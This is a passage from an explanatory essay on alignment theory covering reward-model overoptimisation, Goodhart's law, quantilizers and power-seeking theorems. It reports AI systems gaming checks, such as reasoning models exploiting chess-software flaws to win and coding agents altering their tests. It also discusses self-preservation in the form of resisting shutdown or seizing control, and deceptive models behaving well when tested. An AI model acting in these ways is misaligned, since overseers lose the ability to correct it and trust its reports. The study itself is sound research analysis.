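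The results on model size are mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy questions became more systematic. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, but the trend was noisy. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM points out that error-incoherence fell as Google's Gemma 3 models got larger on four of five groups of questions.

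Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a simple optimiser, which moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, meaning they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. RobertM objects that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, not wrong goals, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a highly capable system would aim at.

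In a summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

That goes well beyond the evidence. Error-incoherence measures what kind of errors a model makes, and says nothing about how many. The model in the last row of the table has the highest error-incoherence and is by far the most reliable. A system could run rings around people and still have a score near 100%, as long as its few remaining mistakes were random. One of RobertM's readers added that variety can be optimal, as it is in rock-paper-scissors. A reply from the research team agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications, and that "coherence" was a confusing word for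 what they had measured. (They originally called it just "incoherence".)

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the study, had earlier proposed a rule of thumb, which *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* quotes. Under this rule, the capability a system brings to a goal is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A system with ten times a person's ability that applied only a quarter of it coherently would therefore still bring about 2.5 times as much capability to a goal as a person who applied all of theirs.

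RobertM also objects that the study assumes away systems that deceive. Sohl-Dickstein replies that a deceptive system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people don't want. That is true once the system acts on its goal. But if it behaved well throughout the tests, they would record only its honest mistakes, which could be as random as those of a system that isn't deceptive. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, so tests like these are weaker evidence of how models behave in ordinary use.

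### Different failures, different controls

People can reduce random errors by repetition. Suppose an AI system makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, at random. If five copies decide independently and the majority wins, the decision is wrong only about 6% of the time. Hägele and colleagues found a similar effect when they averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each question. Variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias didn't change.

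If a system makes the wrong decision because it has the wrong goal, five copies voting on that decision will all vote the same way. People then have to correct the goal or contain the system, and the containment has to withstand a system that may be looking for a way around it. An incoherent system is less likely to keep working on the same gap in its safeguards. But repetition can't always correct its random errors, because many actions can't be undone, and a single mistake at a power plant could cause serious harm.

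*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that even errors that look random have several causes, which need different remedies. Averaging is therefore unlikely to fix all of them.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about flaws in the goals that developers train into AI systems. Bias can arise because a model departs from its training objective, or because the objective departs from what people wanted. Hägele and colleagues think the objectives in their own experiments were close to what people intended. Where an objective isn't close, more capable models may answer more consistently and follow the objective more closely, and most of the remaining error will then come from the objective itself.

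## What happens when a stand-in for human wishes is optimised hard

Nobody can write down everything people want from an AI system, so developers train it on a proxy. For language models the proxy is often a *reward model*, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they will prefer. This network can score any answer, and developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The reward model always makes some errors, and optimising its scores harder can make those errors matter more.

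Economists know this problem as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975 in a paper on monetary policy. The popular version is: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal:

- *Regressional.* Selecting for the proxy also selects for its errors. A basketball coach who picks the tallest applicants will get better players than average, but not the best ones.
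- *Extremal.* The proxy works in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. A two-page answer may be better than a two-line answer, but a fifty-page answer probably isn't better still.
- *Causal.* Changing the proxy need not change the goal. A teacher who alters the marks on a test raises the marks, but nobody learns anything.
- *Adversarial.* Somebody with other goals exploits the proxy. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward.

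Regressional errors occur with any imperfect proxy but are usually mild. Extremal errors can make further optimisation harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that they are also harder to foresee, because a system can behave well for a long time and then change sharply as it scales up.

### The reward-model experiment of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a proxy diverges from the goal it stands in for. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, which they called "gold", as the truth. They had this model compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then used 90,000 of the comparisons to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

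They then optimised a language model's answers against the proxies in two ways. In *best-of-n selection*, the language model wrote $n$ answers to the same prompt and the researchers kept the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the language model unchanged. In *reinforcement learning*, they repeatedly adjusted the language model so that its answers got higher proxy scores.

With both methods the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. To describe this, Gao and colleagues measured how far the distribution of answers had moved from its starting point by KL divergence, and used its square root, $d$, as the distance. These curves fitted the results well:

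$$\text{gain from best-of-}n = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$\text{gain from reinforcement learning} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The gain is the improvement in the average gold score, in standard deviations. $\alpha$ reflects how fast quality improves early on, and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the improvement. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The researchers chose the first curve after seeing results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for $n$ up to 60,000.

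For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence follows from $n$ alone:

$$D_{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 1{,}000$ this is $6.9 - 1.0 = 5.9$ *nats*, a unit based on natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so choosing the best of a thousand answers shifts the distribution by 8.5 bits. If a system always gave an answer from the top thousandth by proxy score, the shift would be $\log_2 1{,}000$, or about 10 bits. The best of a thousand samples falls outside the top thousandth about 37% of the time, so its shift is smaller.

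The table shows what happens with a made-up proxy for which $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$.

| Answers to choose from | Shift in bits | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 8.5 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 11.8 | 0.40 |
| 60,000 | 14.4 | 0.16 |

Quality peaks when choosing from about 43 answers, with a gain of 0.83. Choosing from 60,000 adds about ten bits of optimisation, measured by the proxy's ranking, but loses four-fifths of that gain. By that measure, the optimiser keeps getting more powerful even as readers see its answers get worse.

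We can use these bits to follow one method as it optimises harder, but not to decide which of two methods is optimising harder. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to produce the same improvement, and also to do the same damage. Some changes to a language model add to the divergence without making its answers better or worse by either score, while a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead.

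Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence during training, to keep the language model close to where it started. In this experiment the penalty only had the same effect on gold scores as stopping the training early. (The researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.)

### Why quality falls

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. On average, half of any advantage in score then reflects true quality. An answer that scores 4 points above average is about 2 points better, and one that scores 6 points above is about 3 points better. The proxy overstates how much better high-scoring answers are, but we should still choose the answer with the highest score.

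Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to extremal errors. As optimisation continues, the answers become less like the ones the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The researchers had seen this in other experiments, where optimised models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

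The damage also depends on how often a proxy makes enormous errors. A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values are rare but not vanishingly so. Wealth is heavy-tailed, for example, but height is not. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, no limit on KL divergence, however strict, can guarantee good results.

Suppose one answer in a million exploits a bug and gets a score of a million, though its true quality is only average. These answers add about one point to the average score. If training makes them a thousand times as common, they add about a thousand points, with no benefit to people. Because 999 answers in a thousand are still ordinary, the distribution of answers has moved by less than a hundredth of a bit. When errors are heavy-tailed, there are always rarer answers with still larger errors, so training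 can raise the score in the same way even under a tighter limit on how far the distribution moves.

The proof shows that such a solution exists, but training might not find it. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, however, weakening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit, assuming that true quality has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring many random texts and by searching for strings with unusually high scores on one of the models. Most of the results looked light-tailed. The best string they found was so improbable that a language model would have to move about 19 bits from its original output distribution to use it 1% of the time, which would raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. But the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it could easily have missed a heavy tail.

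This leaves a puzzle, because quality did fall in the 2022 experiment. The most likely explanation is that the errors weren't independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example that shows how much this matters. Suppose the proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers, but noisy for any answer within one standard deviation of average. Nearly all the extremely high scores then go to middling answers that were lucky with the noise. However hard we select, the winner ends up no more than about one standard deviation better than average. The noise in this example is light-tailed and doesn't favour high or low scores overall. (Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.)

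*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model in which the proxy is the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law holds only weakly. If they follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal, then among the highest-scoring options, a higher score goes with a worse result. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this work to errors that depend on the goal.

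### Better proxies and stronger models

An obvious remedy is to improve the proxy. In the 2022 experiment, gold scores were higher when the proxy reward model was larger or trained on more comparisons. A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than guessing, whatever its size.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much more data helps. Using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, they trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best true quality each proxy could achieve. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although for the smallest proxy the logarithm without the square root fitted almost equally well. Their theory also suggests optimising until the KL divergence, in nats, is about the natural logarithm of the number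 of relevant comparisons.

The turning point is at about 6.9 nats with a thousand relevant comparisons and 13.8 nats with a million. The larger dataset increases the achievable gain by only about 40%, so people have to collect a thousand times as much data for a modest improvement. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested the law on real human preferences, or by training a language model against the proxies instead of selecting and reweighting its answers.

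Collecting data in several rounds may help more than collecting it in one large batch. Developers can pause training, collect new comparisons of the language model's latest answers, train a new reward model and continue. If each round behaved like the first, splitting the same distance into $k$ rounds would add $\beta d \ln k$ to the curve for reinforcement learning. At the distance where a single round would peak, ten rounds would give 3.3 times the gain of one. Gao and colleagues derived the formula from simplifying assumptions and expected it to fail for very short rounds, so the exact figure isn't reliable.

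Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for true quality and found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline in quality, and may have made it worse.

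It is less clear whether a more capable language model exploits a flawed proxy more. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked after almost the same shift, and its proxy scores overstated its quality by almost the same amount. In the 2024 study of direct methods, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Both findings suggest that larger models do not necessarily exploit a flawed proxy more.

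But none of these models could plan to deceive a proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their trends might break down once models could, and more recent models have come closer. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told reasoning models to win against a chess engine. Once models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 had worked out that they couldn't beat the engine legally, they often exploited flaws in the software around the game to register a win. A weaker model might not have noticed that it was losing, or found a flaw to exploit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also mentions recent reports of coding agents that altered the tests of their own code to score better.

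A stronger model may depend less on crude errors such as a preference for long answers, but it also seems able to discover exploits that a weaker one would never find. The experiments on length and the chess games don't settle which effect is larger, because they measure different things. The second effect is more worrying for control, because people are less likely to have anticipated the exploits.

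### Optimising less on purpose

If people can't fix the proxy, they can still contain the system by limiting how hard it optimises.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a mathematical argument about an agent that understands its environment and chooses whatever plan will produce the outcome with the highest proxy score. In this model, random behaviour is fairly safe because it takes skill to cause a disaster. For example, a coding agent that makes random changes to power-grid software will struggle to get any of them accepted. But a very capable agent rewarded for reducing outages might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Designers can forbid any trick they know about, but they can't list them all in advance.

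The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a proxy is safe for such an agent only if it contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. Most safe outcomes won't be achievable, so the designers have to convey a very long list of them. The main theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is tells us nothing about any other, which is unrealistic because someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most blackouts. A second theorem allows designers to treat groups of similar outcomes alike, and the paper argues that the burden would still be huge. But that argument assumes that similar outcomes are about equally achievable, so the result is better evidence that the danger is possible than that it is inevitable.

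Even a proxy with very little information can do better than the baseline if the agent optimises it gently enough, a result the paper calls "Goldilocks' Law". This shows that a suitable amount of optimisation exists, but not how to find it.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, had already proposed a way of limiting optimisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of an AI that maximises its winnings on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Her alternative is a *quantilizer*, which works like this:

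1. People specify a trusted set of actions, with a probability for each. These might be the trades that human traders make, and how often they make them.
2. The system ranks the actions by the proxy, which here is expected profit.
3. It picks an action at random from the top fraction $q$, keeping the actions' relative probabilities.

If $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer picks from the top 1% of actions. Each of those actions becomes 100 times as likely as before, and the rest become impossible. The quantilizer applies $\log_2(1/q) = \log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits of optimisation. Since no action becomes more than 100 times as likely, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted set.

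Suppose that one trade in a million would crash the market, and that all such trades are extremely profitable. A system that maximises profit would choose one every time. The quantilizer would have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing one in each decision. This limit holds even if we don't know which trades are dangerous or how much the proxy overrates them.

A limit on KL divergence gives no such guarantee, because KL divergence is an average over all actions. A system could move by the same 6.6 bits and cause a crash 38% of the time if its only departure from normal behaviour were to make the dangerous trades more often. Best-of-$n$ selection is closer to a quantilizer, because it makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely and so multiplies expected harm by at most $n$.

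Limiting harm in this way also limits performance. If one trade in a billion would make a fortune without hurting anybody, the quantilizer will choose it at most once in ten million decisions. Halving $q$ doubles its chance of finding such a trade, but also doubles the upper limit on harm. A quantilizer is therefore least useful for the problems where people most want superhuman help, such as curing diseases that no human plan is likely to cure.

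The trusted set also has to be very safe. If one human trade in a thousand does serious harm, the guarantee for $q = 0.01$ is only that the system will do serious harm no more than 10% of the time. Even a small risk adds up if the system acts often. If each decision has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a crash, the chance of at least one crash in 10,000 decisions is 63%. The guarantee also weakens if the system quantilizes each step of a plan separately. Over ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become $100^{10}$ times as likely, an increase of 66 bits. To keep the original guarantee, people would have to specify a trusted set of whole plans, which is much harder than listing individual trades.

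### The case for a cap

Maier and colleagues want to limit how hard developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. They begin with the gap between what developers intend and what a trained system does. Developers can't express human wishes exactly in a mathematical objective. The trained system also doesn't satisfy that objective perfectly, because the network and its training data are finite and developers stop training before it reaches the best solution.

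Under strong optimisation, this gap is harmless only if large errors are rare enough compared with large real improvements. Nobody can check that in advance, because measuring the errors would require the exact description of human wishes that developers lack. Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default, because a proxy for something as complicated as human preferences leaves so much unconstrained. They argue that an agent capable enough to resist correction could then cause an irreversible loss of control, so developers have to stop optimising before the turning point. Developers could end training early, with a safety margin, or use a network too small to be optimised further.

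The first half of this argument is strong, because no proxy is perfect and the mathematical results show that small imperfections can matter a great deal. The claim that the harmful case is the default is weaker. The theorems cover particular families of errors, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested mostly looked light-tailed. It is also hard to see where the cap should go. Without knowing where the turning point is, nobody can be sure that a cap is below it, unless the cap is so low that it rules out much of what makes these systems useful.

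Developers may be able to find the turning point during training. Quality declined gradually in the 2022 experiment, and the researchers could predict the later part of the curve from the earlier part. A developer could have people rate samples of a system's answers throughout training, and end training or improve the reward model when the ratings begin to fall. This is the best reply to the proposal, and it works as long as people notice the decline and can undo any harm done by then.

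Neither condition is guaranteed. Gao and colleagues measured the gap between a proxy and the gold model, but not that between human ratings and what people really want. They cite an earlier experiment in which a robot hand learned from human feedback to *appear* to grasp a ball. A more accurate model of those raters would have rewarded the same trick. If a system learns to produce work that merely looks good, people's ratings will keep rising after the work's real quality has started to fall, and collecting more ratings won't help.

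A cap on optimisation would also need a unit, but KL divergence isn't comparable between training methods, and the number of training steps is a poor guide to what the finished system can do. Even a strict limit on training wouldn't prevent further optimisation afterwards, because anyone running the system can have it write thousands of answers and keep the one with the highest score.

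## Do strong optimisers seek power? The theorems and their critics

If an AI system learns the wrong goal, people can still retrain it or switch it off unless it stops them. The control argument predicts that a strong optimiser with almost any goal will try to stop them.

Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the reasoning in 2008. His example, which Clark (2026) quotes in *The Veto Variable*, is a robot built only to play chess. Omohundro argued that, unless its designers take precautions, the robot will acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, try to copy itself onto other machines and resist being turned off, because it can't win games while it is off.

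Nick Bostrom generalised the point in 2012. His thesis of *instrumental convergence* holds that some sub-goals help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists the usual candidates: staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, gaining resources and information, becoming smarter, and keeping options open. Keeping one's goals is the least obvious of these. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has a reason to prevent people from making it want as few as possible, because that change would probably lead to fewer paperclips.

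All of this is plausible, but "a wide range of goals" is vague. To claim that most goals favour staying switched on, we need a way to count goals.

### POWER and the theorem of 2021

Turner, Smith and colleagues found one in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). They work with *Markov decision processes*, a standard model in reinforcement learning. The model has a finite set of states, each with a reward, and the agent's actions move it from one state to another. A discount rate, $\gamma$, sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. At $\gamma = 0$ it considers only the next reward, and near $\gamma = 1$ it gives distant rewards almost as much weight as immediate ones.

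They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and write their measure of it in capitals. To find the POWER of a state, we take one possible reward function and work out how much reward an optimal agent could collect from that state onwards. We then average over many possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E_R\left[V_R^*(s) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V_R^*(s)$ is the highest total of discounted rewards that an agent starting in state $s$ can expect under the reward function $R$. We subtract $R(s)$, the reward for the starting state, because the agent cannot control it. The fraction in front turns the total into a reward per step, so that it doesn't grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

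Suppose an agent has two buttons. One shuts it down for good. The other takes it to a junction, where it can choose one of three end states and stay there for ever. If we draw the rewards of all four end states, including shutdown, independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best. Three times in four, therefore, the best one can be reached only through the second button, and in those cases a sufficiently far-sighted agent will press it.

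If the rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The junction has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

The theorem doesn't need independent draws. It covers every way of reshuffling any given reward function's values among the states. If the four end states are worth 10, 5, 2 and 0, there are 24 ways to assign these values. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and the other 18 make the second button optimal. Turner and colleagues proved that if one set of options contains a copy of another, at least as many reshufflings favour the larger set as favour the smaller. For an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run, avoiding shutdown is usually optimal if it could stay for ever in at least two other states. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to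 avoid being eaten by a ghost, though few of them resemble the game's score.

This isn't true by definition, because an action that leads to more POWER can be a detour. In one of their examples, an agent can move to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or to one with a POWER of 2/3. From the first, the agent can reach every end state it could reach from the second, plus one more. But moving to the second is optimal two-thirds of the time.

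Several assumptions limit what we can infer from the theorem. It assumes that the agent is far-sighted. If the agent in the two-button example cared only about its next reward, it would compare the shutdown state with the junction itself and would be equally likely to choose either. The theorem also assumes that the environment is finite and fully visible, and that the agent behaves optimally, which trained systems rarely do in complicated environments.

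The theorem's most important assumption is that every reshuffling counts equally, but training need not produce them equally often. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner later argued that a trained network need not pursue its reward, because rewards determine how training changes the network, and it may learn to pursue something else. The theorem is about optimal behaviour for a given reward function, so connecting it to what a trained network does requires a further argument.

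### Dropping the assumption of optimality

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption of optimal behaviour with a much weaker one, retargetability. A way of making decisions is *retargetable* if changing its settings, such as its utility function, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. Suppose that each setting that leads to shutdown has $n$ reshuffled versions that lead somewhere else, counting no version twice. Then at least $n$ times as many settings avoid shutdown as choose it. In the two-button example, $n$ is 3.

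Many imperfect decision-makers meet this condition. They include agents that are more likely to choose better options but don't always choose the best, agents that accept anything above a threshold, agents that take the best of a few random candidates, and quantilizers. The result also covers agents that choose outcomes at random, and even agents that try to bring about the *worst* outcome.

So the theorem is very general, but its generality makes it hard to use as evidence that more optimisation power brings more power-seeking. A system that picks one of the four end states at random has no optimisation power, yet it avoids shutdown three times in four, as often as a perfect optimiser does on average. If it pressed one of the two buttons at random instead, it would shut down half the time. Under the $e^{kg}$ weighting from the railway junction, with independent rewards, the average chance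 of avoiding shutdown is also 75% at every value of $k$.

A more able system does have more to lose. Suppose people disable the second button, leaving shutdown as the only end state. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the perfect optimiser's average reward falls from 0.8 to 0.5, while the random chooser's stays at 0.5. The perfect optimiser therefore has a reason, which the random chooser lacks, to keep the second button working, and it might give up some reward or take a risk to do so.

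In an appendix to their paper, Turner and colleagues argue that power also depends on skill. Some choice of lottery ticket would win you the jackpot, but nobody would say you have the power to win it. They therefore suggest calculating POWER from the best plan an agent can find. By this measure, an agent can gain power just by learning, without taking anything from anyone. In their example there are five end states, two of which are extremely hard to reach. If rewards are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2, one that can find its way to the three easy end states has 3/4, and one that can reach all five has 5/6.

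Skill also determines whether a system can be retargeted. Turner and Tadepalli use the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores the rooms of a temple. An early learning algorithm, DQN, never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards could make it do so. Suppose a better algorithm can reach a few more rooms, and there is a key in the first room and a sword in one of the others. The agent stays in the first room if the key is worth more, but leaves to get the sword if we swap the two values.

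They speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because a useful method can train a system to do many different things. In 2022 they thought that agents posed no danger of this kind only because those agents couldn't learn the complicated sequences of actions that resistance would take. This limitation is less reassuring now that AI systems can complete software tasks that take people more than a day, although doing such tasks is not the same as evading shutdown.

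### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks these theorems address the wrong claim. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he separates three increasingly strong claims. The first is that power would help agents achieve many different goals, the second is that many agents would pursue it, and the third is that many agents would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. The risk argument needs the third. Money, for example, would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

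An agent can seek POWER without harming anybody. For example, an agent that wants to save the whales has a reason to put itself in a good position to save them. An agent that values being shut down above everything else can best achieve its goal by shutting down.

Thorstad (2026) gives a newer version of the argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, which focuses on the reshuffling. He imagines that he could help an old lady across the street, or rob, blackmail or murder her. Of the 24 ways to reshuffle the values he gives these four outcomes, 18 favour a crime. That doesn't make him likely to commit one, because he could not easily have ended up with those values. Adding a hundred more crimes to the list would raise the share of reshufflings that favour crime to 99% without making him any more dangerous.

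His other main example is Dreamland. Designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states, there are three end states elsewhere, and rewards are assigned independently, the best state is in Dreamland ten times out of thirteen. By the theorem's logic, most far-sighted agents would choose to go there.

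If we accept this conclusion, the danger has an easy fix. The natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and would value them about as much as being switched off. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it means that we can't learn much about an agent's attitude to shutdown by counting states. The objection seems right. The answer depends on how finely we divide up the possibilities, and Tim Tyler found the same difficulty in Yudkowsky's measure, where a printer with room for more digits scores more bits for the same decision.

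An older model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, comes closer to the danger that people fear. It divides the universe into regions and gives an AI a degree of concern for each. The AI will strip resources from any region it doesn't care about whenever this lets it achieve more elsewhere. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, and compares it to the way he grinds coffee beans every morning, caring little for their welfare. He points out that the model takes the AI's concern for each region as given, and that designers would presumably make it care a great deal about the region with people in it. But caring a little would not be enough, because in the model's simplest example the AI takes resources from any region it values less if it can use them to improve one it values more.

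Thorstad shows that the theorems can't forecast what trained AI systems will do, but it doesn't follow that those systems will accept correction. That depends on which goals training produces, and his evidence about those goals is thinner. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also notes that a simple game-playing agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to hoard keys and ignore the chests. He argues that a language model is much less likely to make such a mistake because it can explain what is wrong with doing so.

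A model that can explain a mistake may still make it, however. The small language model that Arghal and colleagues tested also picked up keys it didn't need, and the reasoning models that cheated against a chess engine presumably knew the rules of chess. These failures are minor, and Thorstad is right that no known case of a mislearned goal comes close to what the risk argument requires. But they make it hard to rely on a model's answers to hypothetical questions.

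### When more power is attractive to almost anyone

Tarsney, also a philosopher, tries to preserve what is true in instrumental convergence without assuming anything about rewards over time. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility in a tree of decisions and chance events. We know that it isn't indifferent to everything, but almost nothing else about its goals. No outcome is more likely than another to be its favourite, and no set of values is ruled out.

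Suppose one position lets the agent choose any gamble that another position allows, and more. Tarsney proves that the agent is then more likely to choose the first position. If the first position also lets it improve on every gamble in the second, whatever it wants, it is practically certain to choose the first. More money or computing power might allow roughly this kind of improvement. The agent would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach the first position.

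But most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes and have a choice of two positions. In position A, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can give any one outcome a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The table shows the expected utility of each position for two kinds of agent, which both value an outcome at 1 if it satisfies them and at 0 if it doesn't.

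| Agent | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (all outcomes but one satisfy it) | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please (only one outcome satisfies it) | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers A because it needs protection against a single disaster, while the hard-to-please agent prefers B. We can't rank the two positions by power, in a sense that would predict an agent's choice, until we know something about its goals. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions avoids this problem.

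The main exception is an agent that has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would help achieve nearly any goal, so we can predict that the agent will find it attractive even if we don't know what it wants.

It may still not try to get that power, because it may have a lot to lose. Suppose an AI system can expect to achieve 60% of what it wants by cooperating with people. Trying to seize control would get it everything it wants if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 60%. A system with a 5% chance will cooperate, while a more capable system with the same goal and a 90% chance will try to seize control.

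This gives a better reason than the counting theorems do to expect more power-seeking from stronger optimisers. Power-seeking also depends on the optimisers' surroundings. Tarsney expects that we can learn relatively little about AI systems from instrumental convergence in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power and seeking power usually carries great risks.

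He also points out that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If several friends order a pizza together, and each would gladly accept any topping the others suggested, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents have to compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other. Tarsney leaves open whether AI systems will be in that situation with people, and says it is unclear how hard it will be to give them suitable goals.

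### Correction as a cost or a help

An agent might also welcome correction because it expects to make mistakes. Clark tries to state exactly when it would not welcome it. Suppose an AI expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if left alone, but there is a 10% chance that people will intervene and reduce that by 60 units. The possibility of intervention lowers its expected achievement by 6 units, so it has a reason to make intervention less likely. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal that takes time to achieve and doesn't depend on human welfare.

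The reasoning holds, but Clark concedes that it is "nearly analytic", or close to true by definition, once all the conditions are in place. The informative condition is that the AI must see no value in having its overseers correct either its understanding of its goal or its errors in pursuing it. If it expects them to prevent errors that would lose it 8 units on average, the same oversight leaves it 2 units better off. A stronger optimiser may expect to make fewer such errors, and would then have less reason to keep its overseers.

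Clark also distinguishes protecting people from leaving them in charge. An AI that really aims at human welfare can't achieve it by getting rid of humanity. But it might still benefit from persuading the few people who can switch it off never to do so, unless it counts people's control over their own affairs as part of their welfare.

Nobody knows how well any of this describes present systems. In August 2026, Clark called it an open question whether the most advanced models represent shutdown as a loss. Researchers disagree about how often AI systems treat their goals as settled, and no one has tested whether these systems treat their own competence as beyond correction.

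Behaviour alone would not easily settle these questions. A model might accept correction because it sees value in it, because it has no lasting goal that correction would interfere with, or because it expects resistance to fail. Greater capability could change the model's behaviour, either because it now expects resistance to succeed or because it expects to make fewer mistakes and so sees less value in correction. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to vary how likely resistance is to succeed and how much correction would help, without the model realising it is being tested.

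## The argument that a stronger optimiser cannot be controlled

An AI system could have every reason to resist correction and still be unable to. Whether it would succeed depends on what happens after people intervene. The AI researcher Alex Flint proposed a definition in 2020 that helps to make this precise. He defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set, called its *basin of attraction*, and keeps heading for the same targets if something disturbs it on the way.

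The simplest example of an optimising system is a ball in a valley. Wherever we put it on the slopes, it rolls to the bottom, and if we push it back up, it rolls down again. A satellite isn't an optimising system, because if we nudge it, it stays in its new orbit.

Now suppose the valley also contains a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If someone builds a wall across the slope, a ball on its own will stop there, but the robot can lift it over. The ball and robot together can therefore withstand more disturbances than the ball alone. But the robot also brings new weaknesses. Someone could cut one of its wires, or change a few values in its memory so that it carries the ball to the top instead. No comparably small change to the ball or the valley would send the ball uphill.

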